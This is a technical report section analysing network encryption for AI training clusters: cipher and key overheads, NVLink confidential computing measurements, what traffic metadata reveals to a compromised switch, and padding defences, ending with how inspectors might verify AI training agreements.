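MACsec and Ultra Ethernet each have two sizes because the sender's identifier is optional. PSP's header includes an 8-byte outer UDP header, which lets switches spread its traffic over several routes. IPsec needs the same UDP header to do this, which brings its total to 44 bytes. In tunnel mode it also needs another IP header of 20 or 40 bytes.

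Gradients and checkpoints travel mostly in large packets, so encryption usually takes up less than 1% of bandwidth, or about 7 of a card's 800 gigabits per second. This overhead slows training only while the accelerators are waiting for the network. If they spend 20% of each training step waiting, adding 0.9% to the wait lengthens the step by 0.18%, which would cost about $360,000 on a $200 million training run. The overhead is larger for jobs that send many short messages, as expert parallelism can.

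The longer packets must also fit within the network's maximum packet size. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) requires the headers, data and tag to fit in a single packet. RoCEv2 cards must use a payload size that is a power of two, so if the limit leaves no room for the extra bytes, they switch from 4,096-byte to 2,048-byte payloads. This doubles both the number of packets and the header bytes sent per byte of data. Operators can usually avoid this by raising the limit on every switch and card before they turn encryption on.

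### Cipher hardware

At 800 gigabits per second, a card has to encrypt 6.25 billion 16-byte blocks every second and decrypt just as many. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles each block in 14 rounds. A chip can arrange the rounds like an assembly line, with a different block in each, so the line finishes one block every clock cycle. At a billion cycles per second, a card needs seven of these lines for sending and seven for receiving.

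The tag looks harder to compute quickly, because GHASH keeps a running value Y that depends on every earlier block:

Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cᵢ) · H

But the result is a polynomial in H, so a chip can process several blocks at once. For four blocks:

Y₄ = (Y₀ ⊕ C₁) · H⁴ ⊕ C₂ · H³ ⊕ C₃ · H² ⊕ C₄ · H

The chip computes the powers of H once for each key. In Ultra Ethernet's cluster mode, a receiver that doesn't keep a sender's key also has to derive it again for each packet. This takes three AES operations, plus one for H. A 4,096-byte packet already needs about 260 operations, so these four add less than 2%. For a 256-byte packet, they add about a fifth.

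Software encryption can't keep up with these speeds. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a recent Intel server processor could run AES-GCM at no more than about 13.9 gigabytes per second, even with the processor's AES instructions. A server with eight 800-gigabit network cards, all sending and receiving at full speed, would need about 115 cores for encryption alone.

Switches without cipher hardware do much worse. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel Tofino switch programmed to encrypt RDMA packets using lookup tables. Each pass through the switch completes one AES round for one block, so a 128-byte payload takes 80 passes. The switch reached at most 1.9 gigabits per second on links where unencrypted RDMA ran at 37.2. It used a weak form of AES that turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext and adds no authentication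 tag. Even a faster version would not help with premise 1, because the switch would hold the key.

Network cards with cipher hardware can fill a link, at least at lower speeds. Lawo, Abu Bakar and colleagues, in *Future Data Centers*, set up an IPsec tunnel between two 100-gigabit DPUs and measured its speed with a traffic generator:

| Packet size | Measured speed |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 34 Gb/s |
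| 128 bytes | 58 Gb/s |
| 256 bytes | 73 Gb/s |
| 512 bytes | 95 Gb/s |
| 1,024 bytes or more | 100 Gb/s |

The added headers probably explain part of the loss at small sizes, since they take up a large share of the link. The 100 gigabits per second must include those headers, because a full link has no spare capacity for them. The test therefore shows that the cards kept the link busy, which matters most for premise 4, but it doesn't show that encryption added no overhead. Three of the seven researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes network cards of this kind.

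The cards tested ran at 100 gigabits per second, an eighth of the speed of today's, and the traffic wasn't RDMA. With small packets, they handled tens of millions of packets per second, about what an 800-gigabit card needs with 4,096-byte payloads. The 800-gigabit card still has to encrypt eight times as many bytes per second, which takes more cipher circuits of the same kind. Manufacturers can probably supply these, but a test on a 100-gigabit card doesn't prove that a particular 800-gigabit card can keep up.

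The evidence for MACsec on RDMA is weaker. Inavolu and Hasan report that their DPU encrypts RDMA traffic at the full speed of the link, but give no measurements. In their design, the DPU's software builds the RDMA packets and copies the data through a buffer in the DPU's own memory. That software would probably limit the speed of a real job before the cipher did.

MACsec also requires more cipher hardware than end-to-end encryption. A packet that crosses three switches travels over four cables, so MACsec encrypts and decrypts it four times. Three quarters of that work happens in the switches, so every switch port needs a cipher engine. With IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet, only the network cards need one. An operator has to buy cards that already have the engine, since a software update can't add it.

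### Delay

Encryption can start as soon as the first bytes of a packet leave memory, so it delays them by only about 14 clock cycles, or 14 nanoseconds at a billion cycles per second. Decryption can take longer because the card must not use any data until it has checked the tag, which arrives last. A 4,096-byte packet takes 41 nanoseconds to arrive at 800 gigabits per second, or 328 nanoseconds through one of the eight 100-gigabit ports in Araujo and colleagues' design. If the card already waits for the checksums at the end of an unencrypted packet, waiting for the tag adds almost no delay.

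In a ring all-reduce, each round has to finish before the next can start, so delays add up. If 64 machines sum a gigabyte of gradients and encryption adds 0.4 microseconds to each of the 126 rounds, the total added delay is about 50 microseconds. The transfers take about 20 milliseconds at 800 gigabits per second, so encryption makes the all-reduce about 0.25% longer. The percentage is higher for smaller all-reduces, but the few microseconds of ordinary network delay already in each round limit it.

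Switches often start forwarding a packet before all of it has arrived. MACsec can add more delay because a switch that checks the MACsec tag before forwarding has to wait for the whole packet. On 100-gigabit ports, three such switches delay a 4,096-byte packet by about a microsecond.

### How long a key lasts

A key has a hard limit, because its nonces must never repeat. It also has a softer limit that comes from AES itself. Under one key, AES always turns different inputs into different outputs, so the blocks that hide the data never repeat, while truly random blocks occasionally would. After q packets of L blocks each, an attacker's chance of telling the encrypted traffic from random data is at most about

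(qL)² / 2¹²⁹

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium set a limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on whether the attacker targets one key or many at once. With 4,096-byte payloads, L is 256, so the formula gives odds of 2⁻⁵⁹ at the lower limit and 2⁻⁴⁴, about one in 18 trillion, at the upper. An attacker who succeeded would learn only that the traffic was not random and would not be able to read the gradients. Slightly exceeding the limit is therefore much less dangerous than repeating a nonce.

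Ignoring headers, a card sending 4,096-byte payloads at 800 gigabits per second sends about 24 million packets a second. The table shows how long the card takes to reach various limits at that rate.

| Packets sent under one key | 4,096-byte payloads | 256-byte payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁷ (consortium's lower limit) | 5.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 2³² (a 32-bit packet number) | 2.9 minutes | 11 seconds |
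| 2³⁴·⁵ (consortium's upper limit) | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
| 2⁴⁸ (Ultra Ethernet's packet counter) | 133 days | 8 days |

A training run that lasts months therefore needs many keys, and the protocols differ in how much work each new key takes.

#### Separate keys for each connection

With IPsec, two cards normally run a new key exchange whenever a key expires. In a ring all-reduce, each card sends everything to one neighbour, so a single association carries all its traffic and reaches the lower limit in 5.5 seconds. Across 8,000 cards, this requires about 1,450 key exchanges per second, or eight per second at the upper limit. The load is manageable because each pair of cards does its own exchanges and the messages are small. PSP needs a similar number of new connection keys.

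Lawo and colleagues offer a much stricter option of replacing the key after 2³⁰ cipher blocks, or 17 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes 1.4 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 0.17 seconds at 800. They also write that a confidential training job sets up millions of IPsec connections per second, which seems too high for a job like this one. A ring of 8,000 cards needs 16,000 associations, and even replacing all of them every 0.17 seconds would take fewer than 100,000 exchanges per second.

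MACsec's original 32-bit packet number lasts longer on slower ports. In Araujo and colleagues' design, each 100-gigabit port keeps its own count, which runs out in about 23 minutes.

#### One key for many senders

A key has to be replaced sooner when many cards share it. In Ultra Ethernet's direct mode, one packet limit covers the whole domain, so 8,000 cards sending at full speed would reach a limit of 2²⁷ packets in 0.7 milliseconds and a limit of 2³⁴·⁵ packets in 0.12 seconds. A key manager could hardly replace the key on 8,000 cards eight times a second, let alone more than a thousand times.

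The cards also could not detect that their combined packet count had passed the limit, because the Ultra Ethernet Consortium has each sender count its own packets. The key manager would therefore have to give each card a share of the allowance. For 8,000 cards, each share is about 17,000 packets at the lower limit and three million at the upper, so direct mode suits only small domains or light traffic.

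Cluster mode avoids the problem because each sender has its own key and its own allowance. An operator who prefers the lower limit can set the rekey value to start at bit 27 of the packet counter, instead of bit 32 as in the earlier derivation. Each card then switches to a new key every 5.5 seconds without any extra network messages. The 48-bit counter allows about two million such keys.

Client-server mode does not automatically change keys for packets that the server sends. This is unlikely to matter for checkpoints, because one key can protect 550 gigabytes even at the lower limit. If 8,000 cards load a 10-terabyte checkpoint, each receives about 1.25 gigabytes.

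With automatic changes, the packet limits force the key manager to replace the domain's key only when the 48-bit counter runs low. A card that reaches its limit must drop everything it tries to send in that domain, so cards should warn the key manager beforehand, and an operator should treat that warning as urgent.

### NVLink without encryption

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, which runs on servers with Hopper-generation H100 or H200 GPUs, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed and attests the NVLink switches. It shows what can happen when a designer decides that premise 4 is false.

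According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, traffic between the processor and the GPUs is still encrypted in this mode, so a hypervisor that copies it gets no useful information. But the wiring between the GPUs and switches inside the server is unprotected.

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks whether a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic. The reply confirms it could, but argues that the attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record its traffic is hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might slow the link or corrupt data, and this could alert the owner. The reply calls Protected PCIe mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

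This is a reasonable trade when the wires are a few centimetres long inside a locked server and there are only four switches to attest. It is much harder to justify for Ethernet, because the cables run across the building and attesting the switches would not stop someone from tapping a cable.

#### Encryption in software

Early research gives an idea of how much NVLink encryption could slow training without dedicated hardware. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers needed, so they wrote programs that ran AES-GCM on the GPUs' general-purpose processors. To check this method, they compared their encryption with NVIDIA's on a single H100. The total running times differed by 13% to 16% for image models and about 1% for language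 models.

On four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. One reason was the number of separate encryptions. A ring all-reduce among n GPUs has 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If a training step launches k all-reduces, each GPU therefore performs

4k(n − 1)

cipher operations. GPT-2-XL launches 142 all-reduces per step, which makes 1,704 operations with four GPUs. A small image model launches only five, which makes 60.

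Combining the gradients into fewer, larger transfers greatly reduced the slowdown. With 400-megabyte transfers, GPT-2-XL took three times as long as without encryption, instead of 41.6 times. The researchers gave each GPU only one training example per step for this model, so the encryption overhead was large relative to the computation. The largest slowdowns therefore reflect software encryption in an unfavourable case, and they are weak evidence about network cards with cipher hardware. But larger transfers still help wherever each message has a fixed overhead.

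### NVLink with encryption

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, the links have cipher hardware that runs at close to full speed. Driver support came later than the chips, and before it arrived, one user in the thread couldn't see any NVLink connections in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Another post confirms that the encryption works on eight B200 GPUs, and NVIDIA supports it across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

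It is less clear whether NVIDIA still attests the switches in a Blackwell server. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink path, but do not say whether attestation covers the switches. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) places Blackwell's switches outside the trust boundary and Hopper's inside it. This fits with the fact that confidential mode on Blackwell turns off a feature that needs the switches to read the data.

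If Verma and Drean are right, NVIDIA now relies on encryption instead of attestation to keep data secret from these switches. But its engineers plan to attest the NVLink switches in the next generation of racks, so they apparently still see some value in checking them. To see what happens on Blackwell, an operator can check which devices are listed in the attestation evidence from a B200 or B300 server.

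### Confidential training on eight GPUs

NVIDIA describes Blackwell's confidential mode as providing "nearly identical throughput" to unencrypted operation. It also reports that inference, or running a finished model, reaches up to 98% of unprotected speed. Independent measurements of well-tuned inference agree, with Asad and Grunseid finding losses of about 1% to 3%. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange far more data.

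Asad and Grunseid trained models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first in confidential mode and then without it, using the same disks and GPUs. Verma and Drean compared the same two settings on servers with eight B300 or eight H200 GPUs, with one run per setting. After a warm-up, they took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. The table gives their results as the increase in time per training step.

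| Measurement | GPUs | Training job | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, small add-on only | 42% |
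| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, small add-on only | 48% |

The "small add-on" rows use LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. All four researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to play down the overhead. That makes their higher figures more believable, but both groups may have chosen jobs and settings they already knew how to tune.

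Both groups turned on the processor's memory encryption along with the GPUs' confidential mode. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of a full set of protections against the server's operator. Encrypting traffic to protect it from a hostile Ethernet switch requires only a small part of that set.

#### How much of the slowdown is the cipher?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted exchanges between the GPUs. When they tested NVLink on its own with four B200s, encryption slowed simple transfers by 11% to 18%. They put the loss for collectives at about 10%, but in their results encryption slowed an all-reduce from 185 gigabytes per second to 156, a loss of 16%.

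Lost bandwidth probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. A 16% loss makes each transfer take 19% longer, which would lengthen a training step by 13% only if the GPUs spent about 70% of the step waiting for transfers. Some of the extra time probably comes from a fixed delay on every message. In the same tests, a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.7 without it.

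Verma and Drean found a similar fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell. The delay was 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so the cipher can't be the main cause. They think the GPU's firmware does extra bookkeeping before each exchange, but they couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed. If so, a later firmware version might reduce the delay without weakening the encryption.

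Confidential mode also slows the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Verma and Drean found that starting one computation on a B300 took 26 microseconds, up from 7.4 without confidential mode. A training step needs hundreds or thousands of these commands. A thousand add about 19 milliseconds, which is less than 1% of the 2.2-second steps in Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts job but about a fifth of a 0.1-second step. This helps explain why LoRA, which does less arithmetic per step, lost more speed than full training on both kinds of GPU.

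#### Between servers

Neither group measured training across several servers, which the Ethernet switches connect. On Blackwell, confidential mode would probably slow training much more there, because the data have to pass through the CPUs. Verma and Drean measured 15 gigabytes per second on the fastest path from a B300 server's memory to a GPU, and 4 to 11 on the path that is normally faster. A GPU that receives 10 gigabytes of gradients per step would need at least 0.67 seconds to receive them, compared with 0.1 seconds for direct RDMA at the full speed of an 800-gigabit card.

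Encryption in the network card avoids this detour. If the cipher hardware keeps up, estimates for bytes, delay and keys suggest that encryption takes up around 1% of network capacity, so premise 4 very likely holds for that design. Before committing the whole cluster, an operator can test this on a few racks by running the same training job with the cards' encryption on and off, using the same machines and packet size. The job should include an all-reduce across many servers and some expert-parallel traffic, whose small messages are the most likely to reveal a slow cipher engine.

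## What a switch learns from encrypted traffic

Encryption in the network card adds little overhead, partly because it changes so little about the traffic. The card hides the contents of a packet but sends it at almost the same moment, to the same destination and at nearly the same length as it would without encryption. Premise 5 is that nothing an attacker can infer from this metadata matters. An attacker who controls a switch can infer a lot about the job, such as the size of the model and the length of the run, but very little about the numbers in the packets.

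### What stays readable

The table shows what a switch can read when the cards use Ultra Ethernet's transport security (TSS) in its most protective configuration.

| Readable item | What an attacker can learn from it |
|---|---|
| IP addresses | Which cards exchange data, and roughly how many the job uses |
| Packet size | How much data each packet carries |
| Arrival time | When each exchange starts and stops |
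| Domain number | Which cards share a secret, usually the cards of one job |
| Source number, if used | Which packets come from one card, even if its IP address changes |
| Association number | When the key manager replaced the domain's key |
| Epoch | When a card restarted or rejoined the domain |
| Packet counter | How many packets the card has sent in this epoch |

IPsec and PSP also leave packet addresses, sizes and times visible. An IPsec sequence number counts only the packets from one card to another, while the Ultra Ethernet counter counts every packet a card sends within its domain.

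The counter matters most to an attacker who sees only part of the traffic. In the eight-plane network that Araujo and colleagues describe, a second-tier switch might carry one of a connection's 256 paths, and so about one packet in 256. If it receives a packet numbered 1,000,000 at the end of one training step and a packet numbered 68,300,000 at the end of the next, the card sent about 67.3 million packets in between. This estimate is probably off by only a few hundred. The attacker can multiply it by the average size of the packets the switch carried to get the card's total traffic, including traffic that took other routes.

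Because the Ultra Ethernet Consortium puts side channels out of scope, a card can follow the standard exactly and still reveal everything in the table.

### From a byte count to the size of the model

In a ring all-reduce, each of N workers sends one Nth of its buffer in each of 2(N − 1) rounds. If the buffer holds S bytes, each worker sends

B = 2(N − 1)/N × S

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per number. With 64 workers, each one sends about 276 gigabytes per step. At 4,096 bytes per packet, that is the 67.3 million packets in the example above.

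An attacker can get N from the addresses and B from the counter and packet sizes, then solve the formula for S, which is 140 gigabytes. That could be 70 billion parameters at two bytes each or 35 billion at four. The size of a checkpoint can settle which it is. If the job saves each weight and the optimiser's two values for it at four bytes each, the checkpoint is 840 gigabytes for the larger model and 420 for the smaller.

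The spacing between bursts gives the step time, and the number of bursts gives the number of steps. An attacker can also estimate the run's total computation. The switch would reveal the number of GPUs and the duration, so the attacker would have to guess only the type of chip and how well the job used it. For example, Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs for 54 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so if the GPUs averaged 40% of that, the run used around 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

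### Sharded and pipelined training

It is harder to infer a model's size from traffic in real jobs because a 70-billion-parameter model and its training state usually don't fit on one GPU. Suppose the operator trains 64 copies of the model and splits each copy across 16 GPUs. Each GPU then sums only its own 8.75-gigabyte piece of the gradients with the 63 GPUs that hold the same piece in the other copies, and sends 17.2 gigabytes per step. An attacker who looked at only one GPU's traffic would conclude that the model had 4.4 billion parameters.

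An observer can catch this mistake from the addresses, which show that the 1,024 cards form 16 separate rings. Adding up the pieces from all 16 gives 140 gigabytes again. The traffic through one first-tier switch may be enough to do this. If the switch serves 32 servers with eight cards each, and each copy of the model fills two servers, it is connected to members of every ring.

Other choices by the operator make the estimate less certain:

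- In fully sharded training, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Each step then moves either two or three times the model's size between GPUs, depending on whether they fetch the weights again for the backward pass. An attacker who assumes two when the answer is three overestimates the model by half.
- GPUs in the same server may first sum their gradients over NVLink, so that less data reaches Ethernet than the ring formula predicts.
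- The software may compress gradients, or add up several batches before each exchange.

Pipeline parallelism also adds traffic. A GPU passing activations to the next stage sends the number of tokens times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) times the bytes per number. At two bytes per number, a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 134 megabytes in a model of width 8,192. Someone who sees the transfer size and guesses a common sequence length can therefore work out the width. Pipeline traffic is usually smaller than data-parallel traffic. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that, with each model on 128 GPUs and a batch of 16 per GPU, data-parallel traffic on the data-centre network was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for Llama 3 70B and 29.4 times as large for GPT-3.

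Traffic bursts are also harder to tell apart when exchanges overlap with computation. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes data-parallel exchanges as large and often run alongside other work, so the network can be busy while the GPUs are still computing. An attacker may then have trouble finding where one step ends, but will have many chances to find it if the pattern repeats for weeks.

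### Reconstructing jobs from flow records

Cloud operators already extract much of this information from their own switches. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a tool that Huawei Cloud has used since October 2024 to diagnose slow training jobs. Its customers don't disclose how they configure their jobs, so the tool works from flow records, which list the source, destination, start time, duration and size of each transfer, and the switches it crossed. It has four steps:

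1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs in different jobs don't communicate. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, using the operator's map of the cluster.
2. For each pair of GPUs, it looks for unusually long gaps between transfers, which mark the boundaries between training steps.
3. If a pair's transfers within a step are typically all one size, it labels the pair as pipeline-parallel. Otherwise, it labels the pair as data-parallel. It then corrects inconsistent labels: if A and B share gradients, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well.
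4. It builds a timeline for each GPU, using the end of the data-parallel traffic as the end of each step.

Jiang and colleagues ran the first step on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs and found 19 jobs from one minute of traffic, and the jobs' owners confirmed the result. On five 1,024-GPU jobs, one minute was also enough to label every pair correctly. Without the correction in step 3, accuracy was 96%. For another 1,024-GPU job, the timeline's error was within 0.3% when compared with one recorded by profiling software on the GPUs.

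The paper did not test the tool on encrypted traffic, but most of what the tool uses survives encryption. Separating individual transfers would be harder, because encryption can hide the connection numbers and an attacker would have to rely on gaps in time. The operator also collects records from many switches and has a map of the cluster, while an attacker may control only one switch that sees a fraction of each transfer. However, Ultra Ethernet's domain number would largely do the first step for the attacker.

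Byte counters reveal much less than records of individual packets. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese training cluster, tried to use the switches' byte counters to check the traffic of individual jobs. The counters added up all the traffic in a section of the cluster, so a neighbouring six-server job inflated one job's figures. Sampling every 60 seconds also smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. Someone who controls a switch can avoid both problems by recording the addresses and arrival time of every packet. If the operator copies flow records to a monitoring server, as Huawei Cloud does, an attacker could instead break into that server and get the same information for the whole network.

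### When sizes depend on the data

The metadata described so far reveal a job's structure but not its content. In a dense model, every token passes through every weight, so an all-reduce has the same size whether the batch contains poetry or source code. Even an attacker who recorded a whole run would learn nothing about the training text from these sizes.

Mixture-of-experts models can be different, because the choice of experts (sub-networks) for each token depends on the token. When the experts sit on different GPUs, the GPUs exchange tokens in an all-to-all, where each GPU sends different data to each of the others. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that the total volume depends on the number of tokens, not the number of experts. But how that volume is divided among the pairs of GPUs depends on which experts are chosen for the tokens.

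*MixNet* (2025) reports that only a few pairs of GPUs exchanged much data during the training of Mixtral 8×7B on 128 GPUs. The differences in total volume between experts shrank as training went on, but the traffic between pairs stayed uneven.

The implementation determines how closely the number of bytes sent to each GPU follows which experts the tokens use. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes software that sends a token to a GPU only once, even if the token needs several of that GPU's experts. DeepGEMM sends a copy for each expert the token needs there, so its traffic reveals more. With the first method, if each token uses eight experts and there are 64 GPUs, a GPU holding an expert that every token uses receives at most eight times its even share. Software could also pad buffers with zeros to a fixed size, so that the sizes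 would reveal nothing about the tokens.

The experts chosen for each token can reveal most of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from lists of these choices. On passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. Adding noise to the lists lowered recovery but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should treat expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

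A switch doesn't see those lists. During training, one transfer combines hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the switch sees only its total size. That size might suggest that a batch contained a lot of code or a lot of one language, but recovering sentences from such totals would be far harder than what Nuriyev and Kulp did. The risk is greater when a model is serving users and each transfer contains only a few tokens. *MoEcho* (2025) reports attacks that recover users' inputs from traces of expert activity on CPUs and GPUs, but those attacks rely on observing the processors, which a hijacked Ethernet switch can't do.

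### Fingerprinting models from encrypted traffic

Researchers have tested whether encrypted training traffic reveals the type of model, but only in federated learning, where devices such as phones or laptops train on their own data and send model updates to a central server.

In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used packet sizes, directions and times to distinguish convolutional networks, which mostly process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. They trained three classifiers on 16 recordings and tested them on 23 others. One made no mistakes and the other two made one each. The federated learning server and devices were separate programs on one computer, so the traffic never left the machine. Shuvo and Hossain also acknowledge that the small dataset probably led to overfitting.

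Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, moved the experiment to encrypted Wi-Fi, with an attacker at the access point and two laptops and a small embedded computer as the devices. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases the classifier finds, and has a maximum of 1. Using about five minutes of traffic, the classifiers scored 0.98 to 0.99 on types of model they had trained on, and about 0.88 to 0.91 when the test included unfamiliar ones. The researchers then cut one device's bandwidth to a third of what it needed. Training took 109% longer to converge when they had correctly identified a convolutional network and set the limit accordingly, but 0.1% longer when they mistook it for a recurrent one. Metadata can therefore help an attacker disrupt training as well as spy on it.

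The most recent study, *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), used even less information. It used a radio receiver to pick up the unencrypted scheduling messages with which a 5G base station tells phones when to transmit, and did not observe any packets. From five-minute recordings, it distinguished convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the design behind today's language models) with an average F1 score of 0.93. But its classifier flagged new kinds of traffic as unfamiliar only 11.1% of the time, and otherwise assigned them to one of the three types.

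These results apply only partly to data centres. Traffic on a wired training network is easier to analyse than Wi-Fi or 5G traffic, because there is little interference and the same exchange repeats thousands of times. But in federated learning each device sends its whole update through one access point, whereas a training cluster shards the model and spreads the packets over hundreds of paths. Few attackers would also need a classifier to identify a frontier model's architecture, since almost all frontier models are transformers. For a training cluster, the arithmetic on byte counts and the results of Jiang and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they show how to infer a job's size and layout without examples of similar models.

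### Who would use the information

A rival company could learn how large the next model is, how many GPUs are training it, whether the job keeps crashing, and when the run ends, which gives a rough release date. It would not get the weights, the data or the training methods. Companies keep some of these facts secret, but many leak through employees, suppliers and electricity use anyway, so protecting them would probably not justify an expensive defence by itself.

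A government might care more, since the size and timing of training runs indicate what another country's laboratories will soon be able to do. A government planning sabotage could also use the timing of checkpoints to choose when interference would do the most damage. For a company that fears only the theft of its model, premise 5 holds for dense models and very probably for mixture-of-experts training too, but it fails for an operator that has to hide that a run is happening or how large it is.

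### Hiding the pattern

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove a lower limit on what an observer learns about which of two activities produced the traffic:

I ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

I is the information in bits. Δ is how much a traffic measurement, such as average burst size, differs between the two activities before encryption. C is how much the system distorts the traffic on its way to the observer, L is how sensitive the measurement is to distortion, and ρ is the share of the difference that the observer's equipment preserves. If C is less than Δ/2L, some leakage is certain. To avoid this, a defender has to increase the distortion, which takes more bandwidth or time.

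Padding is the simplest way to hide the size of a gradient exchange. If an operator rounds each one up to the next power of two, the 140-gigabyte exchange becomes 256 gigabytes, and an attacker learns only that the true size is between 128 and 256. This makes the network carry 83% more data. If the accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for the network, steps take about 17% longer, which would add some $33 million to a $200 million run. The encryption itself would add about $360,000. Rounding up by at most 10% would add no more than $4 million, but an attacker could still work out the size of the model to within a tenth.

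Constant-rate traffic also hides burst sizes and step times, because each card sends packets at a fixed speed all the time and fills the gaps with encrypted dummy packets. At full speed, a card that normally sends a fifth of the time would send five times as much data. Real transfers would not slow down if the network could carry it, but the dummy traffic would use electricity and leave no network capacity for other jobs. At half speed, there would be less dummy traffic, but real transfers would take twice as long and steps would be 20% longer. Neither version hides which cards communicate or when the run starts and ends.

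Published overheads for defences that disguise traffic come mainly from research on hiding which website someone visits. Among the schemes that Liu and colleagues survey, Walkie-Talkie adds about 31% to bandwidth use and 34% to delay. STAP, a newer scheme, uses 18% more bandwidth and reduces the attacker's accuracy to 48.3%. These figures are probably too optimistic for a training cluster, because a training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, so an attacker can average out random disguises. After 10,000 steps, the random error in the average step time is a hundred times smaller than in a single measurement.

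Random delays would also slow training considerably. If each of several thousand cards independently waited up to a second before every exchange, at least one would nearly always wait almost the full second, holding up all the others. Giving every card the same random delay would reduce the average wait to half a second, but a switch could still average out the delays over many steps.

Mixing several jobs on the same switches hides them only from someone who reads just the total byte counts, because the addresses still separate the jobs. Putting the jobs in one secure domain would remove their separate domain numbers, but one compromised card could then decrypt every job's traffic. Mixing also creates congestion, which *MonkeyTree* aims to avoid by moving jobs around until their data-parallel traffic no longer competes.

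Some measures are much cheaper:

- An operator can encrypt everything after the security header, as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium recommends.
- It can add MACsec on the cables, which hides the domain number and counter as well as the addresses from someone tapping a fibre, though not from a hijacked switch.
- It can pad mixture-of-experts exchanges to a fixed size. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* reports a test with 1,024 tokens per GPU and deliberately uneven choices. The busiest GPU had up to 1.9 times as much expert work as an even split would give it, and the traffic grew by less than the work. Padding every GPU's incoming traffic to match the busiest would therefore have less than doubled it.

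### Verifiers who want the visibility

If countries agreed to limit the training of large AI models, inspectors might have a right to this information, because they would need to check what a data centre was doing without relying on its owner's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers attaching network taps, which record traffic, to network cards or switches. It judges this easier than tapping the links between chips, because connections between servers use more open standards and carry around 100 gigabytes per second rather than terabytes per second. But the taps would record less of the computation.

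Metadata alone would give an inspector only weak evidence if the operator wanted to cheat. The operator could hide a job with the same padding and dummy traffic that hide it from spies, or produce traffic that looks like a permitted job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the pattern of communication between the chips in a server could help classify their work, but cautions that training and inference both spread work across chips at that scale. It also notes that the operator could break a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

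Other proposals therefore go beyond traffic patterns. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data centre and records a timestamped hash of it. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that the declared jobs produce traffic matching those hashes. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator would also have to keep the keys and nonces, because the same data encrypted under a different nonce gives a different hash.

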